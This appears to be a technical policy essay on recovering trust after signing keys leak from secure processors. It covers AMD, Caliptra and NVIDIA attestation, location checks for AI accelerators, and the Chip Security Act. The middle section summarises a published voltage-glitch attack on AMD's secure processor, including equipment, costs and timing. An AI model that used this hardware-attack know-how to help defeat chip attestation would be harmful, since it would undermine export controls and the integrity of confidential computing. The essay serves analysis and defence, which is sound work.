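Revoking a single chip is harder with AMD's certificates than with Intel's. AMD publishes a revocation list for each product line, but a standard revocation list identifies a certificate by issuer and serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. An entry meant for one chip would therefore match every chip under the same issuer. AMD could refuse to create more certificates for a suspect chip, but existing ones would remain valid for up to seven years. The practical remedy is for relying parties to block the chip's identifier, which appears in each certificate.

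AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an alternative for cloud companies. They request certificates and key material from AMD's server and load the key onto their machines. A separate AMD key signs these certificates.

### A glitch that unlocked every version

AMD's hash chain should have limited the damage from a stolen key to one version, but Buhren and Krachenfels found a way around it without reversing any of the hashes.

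The secure processor starts from code in read-only memory (ROM), which no update can change. The ROM code loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, checks the key's hash, and uses it to verify the firmware that runs next. Buhren and Krachenfels wrote their own public key to the flash chip. They soldered two wires to the connection through which the processor sets its supply voltage, and briefly lowered the voltage during the hash check. Occasionally the check went wrong and the ROM code accepted their key.

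The attack needed a roughly $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash programmer. Each attempt took around three seconds, and fewer than one in 500 succeeded, but the equipment restarted the machine automatically after each failure. Once the researchers had tuned the timing for each chip, the attack took an average of 13.5 minutes to succeed on a first-generation EPYC processor and 46.5 minutes on a third-generation one.

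They then labelled their own program as version 255. The ROM reads the boot loader's SVN from the header of the firmware it loads, and this header passed verification because the researchers had signed it with the accepted key. The ROM therefore passed on the secrets for the highest version. Buhren and Krachenfels used these secrets to compute the third-generation chip's VCEK for every possible combination of versions. As proof, they published signatures over the title of their paper, which anyone can check against AMD's public keys.

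Someone who stole Intel's microcode-signing key could do much the same to SGX, because he could also choose the version number. As with Foreshadow, an attacker can extract the secrets from his own chip and use them to forge attestations. If AMD's key server does issue certificates for versions that haven't been released, he could also attest as an unreleased version.

### What AMD has changed since

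AMD acknowledged the findings in 2021 but gave Buhren and Krachenfels no official statement about the attack. Its 2025 specification contains two relevant changes, both for Turin, a newer EPYC generation. The TCB version now includes a fifth SVN, labeled "fmcSPL", where "fmc" probably stands for "first mutable code", the earliest firmware that an update can replace. The chip's identifier is now an 8-byte random serial number, whereas on the older chips Buhren and Krachenfels studied, it came from the same secret as the old fixed key.

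Neither change alters the principle. A Turin certificate still lists version numbers, so an attacker who could make the ROM accept his code and version number would presumably still get the matching secrets. The specification does not cover protection against voltage glitches, so it does not establish whether Turin's ROM resists them better. Milan chips cannot get new ROM code and are also vulnerable to the software attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. A relying party can at least exclude Milan chips, because each certificate names the product.

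### Keys that depend on the code itself

Buhren and Krachenfels proposed that AMD derive the key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. They took the idea from the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body.

A DICE chip has a device secret U that only its unchangeable boot code can read. When the chip starts, this code hashes the first stage of firmware, combines the hash with U, and blocks access to U until the next restart. It gives the first stage only the result. The first stage then does the same for the second:

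- C1 = F(U, hash of stage 1)
- C2 = F(C1, hash of stage 2)

F is a one-way function. Each stage can derive a signing key from its own value and sign a certificate for the next stage's key, so the chip builds part of its certificate chain itself and needs no server to certify a new key after an update. The standard leaves many choices to chip makers. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies several of them, including the size of the device secret and how DICE works with firmware signature checks.

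Under this scheme, the glitched AMD chip would have hashed the attackers' program and given them secrets specific to that program. Labelling it version 255 would not have helped them, since no relying party would approve its hash. The protection still depends on the boot code measuring the program correctly. A different glitch might make it hash the wrong program or leave U readable, and Buhren and Krachenfels note that no model covers every possible fault.

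### What a harmless update does

DICE has a drawback when the maker changes firmware for reasons unrelated to security. Suppose a chip runs release A with SVN 2. Release B corrects a fan setting and keeps SVN 2, while release C fixes a security flaw and raises the SVN to 3.

| Event | Key bound to the version | Key bound to a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless update from A to B | Same key | New key |
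| Security fix from B to C | New key | New key |
| C needs data that B encrypted | C can derive the older key | C cannot derive B's key |
| Operator returns from B to A | Same key | A's old key, which cannot open B's data |
| Attacker runs his own code as version 255 | Keys for every version | A key for the attacker's code only |

After the fan update, a version-bound chip looks the same to the hospital. A measurement-bound chip has a new key and reports an unfamiliar hash, so the hospital must learn that B is legitimate before it can trust the chip again. Any data tied to the old key must also be transferred to the new one, for example by having A encrypt it for B before the update. Buhren and Krachenfels accept that their proposal has these drawbacks. They consider it stronger purely on security, but could not judge whether it would suit AMD's firmware without knowing AMD's requirements.

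Version numbers also have an administrative advantage over firmware hashes. Intel and AMD can certify a future version's key because they know the version number in advance, but they can't know the firmware's hash until the firmware is finished.

### Caliptra uses both

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, published by the industry group CHIPS Alliance, that companies can build into data-centre chips. A root of trust is the part of a chip on which its other security checks depend. The Caliptra specification requires the surrounding chip to measure the code and configuration it starts with. Caliptra stores these measurements and reports them in signed attestations. CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to use the reference hardware design and firmware unmodified.

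Caliptra's attestation keys follow DICE, so they change with the measured firmware. Caliptra also has a key ladder, a one-way chain like SGX's that is tied to the firmware's SVN. A chip can encrypt stored data with secrets from this ladder, and the data stays readable after a fan-control update or a security fix. Old firmware cannot read anything encrypted under a later SVN. Together, the two mechanisms give a relying party evidence about the exact code and let the chip's owner keep stored data across releases.

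CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* is stricter about old firmware than SGX, where an owner can still run old microcode but cannot obtain the new keys. Under the specification, fuses hold the lowest acceptable SVN, and the ROM checks each firmware image against it before running the image. This stops an attacker who controls firmware delivery from installing an old release that still has a valid signature. Fuses are permanent, so an operator who raises the minimum cannot return to an earlier SVN if the new release is faulty.

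The fuse list that CHIPS Alliance publishes for the ROM code shows two further provisions for recovery:

- **Signing keys.** Separate fuses record which of the manufacturer's public keys the chip should no longer accept. If a thief steals one signing key, the manufacturer can have chips reject it and use another, provided those chips receive the instruction first.
- **Added randomness.** Beside the 512-bit seed for the device secret there is a 256-bit value called field entropy. As the name suggests, an owner can add it after the chip leaves the factory. Someone who copied only the factory secret could not compute keys that also depend on this value. A TCB recovery adds no new secret to an SGX chip.

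The list gives 128 bits to the firmware SVN. If each increase uses up one bit, a chip can raise its minimum SVN 128 times, so Caliptra has a fixed number of recoveries, as Intel's chain does. Another fuse turns off SVN checking, so a chip that contains Caliptra may not enforce a minimum.

### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

NVIDIA introduced full confidential computing with the H100, a GPU of its Hopper generation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an analysis by outside researchers, traces the attestation. The verifier runs in a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor:

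1. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies one for its attestation key and one for its device identity key, and the driver supplies three that lead up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
2. It asks NVIDIA's status service whether any of these certificates is revoked.
3. It requests a report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report holds 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card.
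4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct measurements for those versions.
5. It compares the measurements. If any differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails.

NVIDIA calls the signed lists Reference Integrity Manifests. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes the public service that supplies them, with separate entries for individual driver and VBIOS releases. The manifests serve the same purpose as TCB Info does for SGX, but the hospital matches exact hashes instead of checking that each security version number is high enough.

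Exact matching of measurements can reject healthy hardware. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by blowing fuses that permanently turn off the bad channels. The GPU still works normally, but its measurements change, and drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. NVIDIA told customers that the resulting attestation failures were not a security vulnerability.

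The next generation, Blackwell, starts in a similar way. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a security processor in both generations boots from ROM and verifies the first piece of firmware, which then verifies and loads the GPU's main firmware. Blackwell also supports remote attestation, since Intel (2026) listed both the H100 and Blackwell's B200 in June 2026 as GPUs that its Trust Authority service can attest. NVIDIA's attestation guides do not describe a later GPU generation, but its newer networking chips, including the ConnectX-9 and the NVLink6 switch, support attestation, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

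### Does a security fix change the GPU's key?

NVIDIA does not say whether its accelerators work this way in *GPU Claims*, which lists everything its verifier checks, or in its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. The best evidence comes from a paper written outside NVIDIA, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, which reports that the GPU derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and certain firmware measurements. If that is right, the key changes whenever that firmware changes, even when the update fixes no security flaw.

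NVIDIA's verifier checks whether a firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate matches the one in the report, and it has an error code for a mismatch. This suggests that the key belongs to particular firmware, since the certificate would otherwise have little reason to carry the identifier. The check could also expose a thief who signs a report about new firmware with a key stolen under the old firmware.

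The missing detail is which firmware a GPU's attestation key depends on. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives this detail for BlueField-3, a network processor. One of that chip's certificates contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the next contains a hash of the runtime firmware. If a GPU's attestation key depended only on the first changeable firmware, a flaw in later firmware could leak the key, and repairing that later firmware would not change the key. Someone who had stolen it could keep signing reports, including reports that list the repaired version.

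The device identity key has a different weakness. It comes from the fuses, does not depend on any version, and signs the certificate for each new attestation key, so after an ordinary update the GPU can certify its own new key without contacting NVIDIA. But anyone who extracted the identity key could certify their own attestation keys for any firmware, past or future. No update could repair that, so NVIDIA would have to revoke the GPU's certificate.

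### How NVIDIA retires firmware and GPUs

NVIDIA marks a driver or VBIOS version as unacceptable by revoking the certificate for that version's list of measurements. Every GPU running the version then fails attestation, and NVIDIA tells users to switch to a version it has not revoked. This requires no change to the GPU itself.

NVIDIA can also take the milder step of putting a certificate on hold, which the general standard for certificates defines as a suspension that the issuer can lift. NVIDIA's verifier then adds a warning to its result. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* from NVIDIA mentions a hold as a possible status for a version's measurements. A hold could serve as a grace period, but the matrix does not give it a fixed length or say that every security fix leads to one.

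The status service responds in real time, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. The verifier can include a random number in its request and check that the response contains the same number, so a dishonest operator cannot replay an old response. An Intel list, by comparison, can remain usable for about a month after it becomes outdated. However, the live check requires a connection to NVIDIA, and Intel designed DCAP partly for data centres whose machines have no internet access.

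NVIDIA can revoke a single GPU because each one has its own identity certificate. It advises the owner of a revoked GPU to stop using the device and replace it. An SGX owner whose certificate Intel revokes for one version may still have valid certificates for other versions, but NVIDIA's guide describes no equivalent way to return a revoked GPU to use.

Protection against reinstalling old firmware is harder to assess. NVIDIA added firmware revocation and countermeasures against induced faults over its Turing and Ampere generations, before Hopper. In its compatibility matrix, NVIDIA states that it does not support rolling back Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on servers that use its security features. It does not explain whether the hardware blocks the older firmware or whether NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. Either way, attestation should expose the older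 version, but only if NVIDIA has revoked that version's measurements or the hospital sets its own minimum version.

The table compares these designs with SGX.

| Question | Intel SGX | AMD SEV-SNP | Caliptra | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the key depend on the firmware? | Yes, on its security version | Yes, on its security version | Yes, on its measured contents | Probably on part of it, but NVIDIA's guides do not say |
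| Who certifies the new key? | Intel certifies the PCK, which vouches for the attestation key | AMD's key server, on request | The previous boot stage on the chip | The GPU, with its fixed identity key |
| How does a relying party recognise an old version? | By its status in TCB Info | By comparing the certificate's numbers with its own minimum | By its measurements, and the ROM can refuse versions below a minimum | By a revoked or suspended certificate for that version's measurements |
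| Can the maker revoke one chip? | Yes, for one version or entirely | Apparently not through its revocation list, but relying parties can block the identifier | Depends on the company that builds the chip | Yes, and the owner then needs a replacement |

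## What would recovery require on a fleet of AI accelerators?

Suppose an AI company owns 100,000 accelerators that it may use only in the country where they are installed. A regulator checks their location by sending each chip a random challenge and timing the signed reply, since a distant chip cannot reply quickly. Then researchers publish a flaw in the chips' firmware that lets an owner copy the signing keys. The company could now ship the accelerators abroad and leave an ordinary computer in the data centre to answer the challenges with the copied keys.

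To make the replies trustworthy again, the chip maker would need its own version of TCB recovery, with six steps.

| Step | How SGX does it | Can the maker add it to installed accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| Release signed firmware with a higher SVN | Intel signs new microcode | Yes, if the chips already check signatures and versions |
| Derive a new device key | The chip combines its root keys with the CPUSVN | No |
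| Certify the new key | Intel issues a PCK certificate for the new version | Yes, once the chip has a new key |
| Publish the status of each version | Intel updates TCB Info | Yes |
| Set a deadline | Intel's standard list enforces the fix after 12 months | Yes |
| Attach a consequence to missing it | Relying parties withhold their secrets | Only with the owner's cooperation, or from outside the chip |

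### The step that belongs in the factory

Chip makers have to build key derivation into the chip when they manufacture it. As in SGX, the chip needs a root secret that its updatable firmware can never read, and fixed circuits or boot code that combine this secret with the firmware's version or hash. An update cannot supply these later, because old firmware that could read the secret may already have leaked it.

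The new firmware could instead generate a random key unrelated to the old secret. But the maker could not tell whether a request to certify that key came from the chip or from someone who had stolen the old secret. To rule out an impostor, a technician could check the hardware on site, install the firmware and record each new public key. One visit might cover thousands of accelerators in the same building, but the next flaw of this kind would require another visit.

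NVIDIA's installed GPUs may already derive their attestation keys partly from their firmware, but NVIDIA's guides don't give enough detail for a regulator to rely on this.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building much more into the hardware. Its design, flexHEG, puts each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator's work and signs claims about it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that makers might need one to four years to add such hardware to all leading designs, and that older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If makers started now, it would be complete between mid-2030 and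 late 2034, though the older chips would still work after that.

Petrie and Aarne also consider parts that owners could fit to existing machines, such as a replacement network card or a plug-in management module. A new part could have its own root secret and derive its keys properly. But its signature would prove only that the part was genuine, and an owner might separate it from the accelerator. TEE.fail describes an attack that exploited a similar gap, in which the attackers presented a GPU in another computer as their own.

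### What an owner loses by refusing

With SGX, the cloud company installs the fix because the hospital would otherwise withhold its decryption key. An AI company that trains its own models on its own accelerators has no such customer. It already has the training data and the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), and the chips calculate just as well with old firmware. Patching requires some downtime, and if the company wants to deceive the regulator, patching also removes its means of doing so.

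The incentive to patch that SGX creates applies to accelerators that handle other people's secrets, because customers who rent GPUs for confidential work can refuse out-of-date machines. Petrie and colleagues also suggest encrypting a model's weights so that only particular devices can decrypt them. A developer could then withhold a valuable model from any data centre that had not patched its chips.

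For location checks or limits on training, someone has to penalize owners who refuse to update. FlexHEG builds the penalty into the chip. The guarantee processor could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block the accelerator if the owner did not install one. The responsible parties could shorten the interval in an emergency.

For accelerators already in use, Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator. The regulator could withhold renewal until auditors had received evidence that the owner was following the rules. But the owner has to install this firmware, and an owner who intends to break the rules has good reason to refuse.

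A block inside the chip also depends on the flawed firmware. If the flaw lets an owner run his own code, he may be able to remove the block before the deadline. The block would therefore work well against owners who are merely slow to patch, but the regulator also needs a penalty for determined cheats, imposed from outside the chip when a machine stops giving valid replies under the new version.

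Losing access to future chips is one such penalty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said his company would adopt NVIDIA's monitoring tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

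His answer suggests that the threat can work on a business that expects to buy again. It has little effect on a smuggler, who never had NVIDIA's approval to lose. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to US senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

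### Who approves an update

Intel alone signs SGX microcode. If several states rely on the same accelerators, they may not want one company or government to have that power. Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it.

With a threshold of three out of five, a thief would need three parties' keys to install malicious firmware, and it would take three refusals to block a repair. Raising the threshold to four makes theft harder, but then two parties can block a repair by refusing, and one of them might be exploiting the flaw.

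Petrie and Aarne would allow the number of signatures required to vary by type of update. A security repair could need fewer signatures than a change to the rules that the chip enforces, although the parties would have to check that a supposed repair did not change those rules. A compulsory update interval makes disagreement more dangerous, because every chip in the fleet stops if the parties cannot agree on any update for three months. They could reduce this risk by requiring fewer signatures to renew the existing firmware unchanged.

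### Choosing a deadline

The cost of a deadline depends on how quickly owners patch. In the following illustration, the fleet has 100,000 vulnerable chips on the day the fix comes out, and the unpatched share halves every 52 days:

unpatched chips after t days = 100,000 × 2^(−t/52)

One vulnerable chip that the regulator still accepts for one day counts as one vulnerable chip-day. Adding up these days from the release of the fix to the deadline gives:

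vulnerable chip-days = 100,000 × (52 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/52))

| Enforcement begins | Chips cut off | Vulnerable chip-days before then |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Day 30 | 67,000 | 2.5 million |
| Day 90 | 30,000 | 5.2 million |
| Day 180 | 9,100 | 6.8 million |
| Day 365 | 800 | 7.4 million |

Enforcement at day 90 cuts off about 30,000 chips. Waiting until day 365 reduces this to about 800 but adds 2.2 million vulnerable chip-days. Most exposure comes early, when few owners have patched, so even a 90-day deadline prevents less than a third of the exposure that a 365-day deadline would allow.

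The 52-day figure comes from the survey of BIOS updates and measures only how soon a fix was available, so real adoption would be slower. If the unpatched share halved every 104 days, a 90-day deadline would cut off about 55,000 chips after 6.8 million vulnerable chip-days, and a 365-day deadline would cut off about 8,800 chips after 13.7 million vulnerable chip-days.

The formula also assumes that every owner patches eventually. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 chips belong to owners who never will, and the rest follow the 52-day curve. At day 90, the regulator would cut off about 33,600 chips, and only 15% of them would belong to these owners. At day 365, it would cut off about 5,700, and 87% would be theirs. Waiting a year makes it easier to tell owners who refuse to patch from those who are merely late, but it also gives those who refuse a year to use the flaw.

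Under a compulsory interval like flexHEG's, by contrast, each chip's deadline runs from its last update. Suppose the chips' due dates fall evenly across a 90-day period and each owner updates on the due date. The average chip would get the fix after 45 days, for a total of 4.5 million vulnerable chip-days, and no chip would have to stop. This assumes that owners comply and that the fix is ready when the first chips come due.

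AI accelerators have one advantage over the machines in the BIOS survey because far fewer companies make the boards and far fewer owners have to install the fix. In its May 2026 introduction to Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service, NVIDIA mentions hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud fleet. An operator of that size could patch more chips with a single decision than the whole illustration contains.

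Concentrated ownership could make the patching delay much shorter, though no published survey of accelerator patching shows that it does. It would also mean that chips are patched in a few large batches rather than gradually. If one operator with 20,000 chips missed the deadline by a week, the regulator would have to cut them all off at once or make an exception. When a GPU's attestation depends on a protected virtual machine, the operator also has to keep the server's Intel or AMD processor up to date, which can still mean waiting for a BIOS update.

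### Offline clusters, long runs and physical possession

A cluster without an internet connection can still go through a recovery. The operator carries the signed firmware in on a drive, installs it, and later carries the chips' signed attestations out. The regulator needs a current list of versions, but the chips do not. Timed location checks need an immediate reply, so they cannot work offline, and inspectors would have to visit the cluster to confirm where it is.

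To enforce the deadline itself, the chip also needs a clock that the owner cannot stop or turn back. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a design requirement. A chip without such a clock could count its hours of operation, but then an owner who used it only occasionally could keep old firmware for years.

An update that restarts the chips interrupts an entire training run, which can spread one calculation across many thousands of chips for months. Developers limit the loss by saving the model's weights at intervals and resuming from the last copy. With updates every three months, an eight-month run would need at least two pauses. The operator could plan for those, but an emergency fix would come without advance notice.

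Recovery also makes records that chips signed earlier doubtful. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count the operations used to train a model. Each chip keeps a log of the operations that it and every contributing chip have performed, and attaches the log to the data it sends. The receiving chip adds those entries to its own log. Suppose an operator steals the key of one chip with old firmware and uses it to sign a log that omits half the operations. Chips with repaired firmware would copy the false entries and pass them on, signed with their new keys.

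To prevent this, repaired chips would have to treat data from the old version as being of unknown origin. The scheme already restricts such data so that nobody can disguise the result of one training run as ordinary input to the next. Either an auditor must confirm where the data came from, or the chips must wait before using it, possibly for months. An honest company in the middle of a run could therefore face an audit or a long delay because of a flaw it didn't cause or exploit.

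An owner with physical access to the chips can also attack the hardware directly, which a new version number does not prevent. FlexHEG's enclosure is supposed to detect this and erase the chip's secrets, including the key that signs its claims. It could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. Either response rules out an ordinary recovery, because the chip can no longer prove its identity. After a false alarm, an honest owner would need the maker to restore or replace the device.

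Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. They were also designed to protect cryptographic processors. An accelerator gives off far more heat, which its enclosure must release without giving an attacker a way in. For agreements that allow inspections, an enclosure that only reveals tampering may be enough. An owner might open a few enclosures without anyone noticing, but would find it hard to do so across a large part of a data centre.

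### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that is not yet law, would make the security of chips after export a legal requirement. Faisal writes that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it, with two other export-control bills, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

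The requirement has become looser since the first draft. Rep. Huizenga's office, in *Chip Security Act* (2025), published a text that gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips it covers. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site.
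- Periodic certifications by a company with US headquarters that it still controls all the chips.
- Location checks in which a trusted server times a signal to the chip.
- Other mechanisms that the Secretary approves.

The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that a House committee approved a substitute version of the bill by 42 votes to none. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That text gives the Secretary one year to require a mechanism that enables "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Rehman objects that a year is too long and that owners can prepare for inspections that are periodic rather than random.

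That central requirement does not mention firmware updates or replacement keys. The Secretary could argue that a mechanism whose keys have leaked no longer provides reliable verification, and require recovery on that ground. But the text also limits the Secretary to techniques feasible on the date of enactment, which would make it hard to demand key-derivation hardware that makers have not yet designed. An exporter that relied on site audits would need no keys in the chip, so it could ignore the problem of stolen keys.

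The March text applies to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It therefore appears not to cover accelerators already installed abroad unless they move or change hands. It also does not cover accelerators that stay in the United States.

Huizenga (2026) offered a different version as an amendment to the defence bill in June. It begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them. Such an assessment could consider recovery before the Commerce Department chose a mechanism.

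The government does not appear to be planning to run a recovery system itself. The Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to create work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (CBO, 2026). They would write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Chip makers would presumably still publish the status of firmware versions and certify new keys.

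NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool already does part of what recovery would require. Once a day or on demand, it compares each GPU's signed measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and records a pass or a failure. Martin reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no date for the requirement.

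This covers the status check in the six-step procedure. The software on the customer's machine can only read data, so it cannot install a fix or stop a GPU that fails the check. It also supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. A neocloud with older Hopper GPUs could use the monitoring, but NVIDIA would not learn from the daily check whether those chips were running genuine, current firmware.

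### Objections to remote control

In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued against building in controls that could remotely disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. NVIDIA called such a control a permanent flaw and a gift to hackers. Its GPUs also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, so an attacker who took over a kill switch could do harm far beyond AI data centres. NVIDIA compared the idea to the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but gave the US government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip.

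The objection applies fully to a command that stops chips on demand, but most of a TCB recovery needs no such command. An SGX machine keeps running after Intel marks it out of date. NVIDIA supports "timely patching" with the user's knowledge and consent. That position is compatible with every step up to the deadline, and with a penalty outside the chip, such as losing the right to buy more chips.

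An expiring authorisation lies in between. A thief who stole the key that signs authorisations could keep chips running when they should have stopped, but could not use it to stop a chip whose authorisation was still valid. The risk of a shutdown comes from whoever can legitimately withhold the next authorisation. A foreign buyer has reason to regard this as a slow kill switch, because a government could order the maker not to renew.

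Buyers and their governments already have such suspicions. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door, and NVIDIA denied that they did. When Congress moved to put the three export-control measures into the defence bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

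FlexHEG addresses part of this objection. Its design would be open to inspection, several parties would have to approve each update, and the circuit that responds to tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But a buyer outside the group that approves updates would have no more control than if a single maker approved them.

The industry has also questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing,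 and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account. NVIDIA's decision two weeks later to make its own tool compulsory for some customers supports Foster on location tracking, but it does not show whether NVIDIA could give those GPUs new keys if an owner stole their identifying keys.
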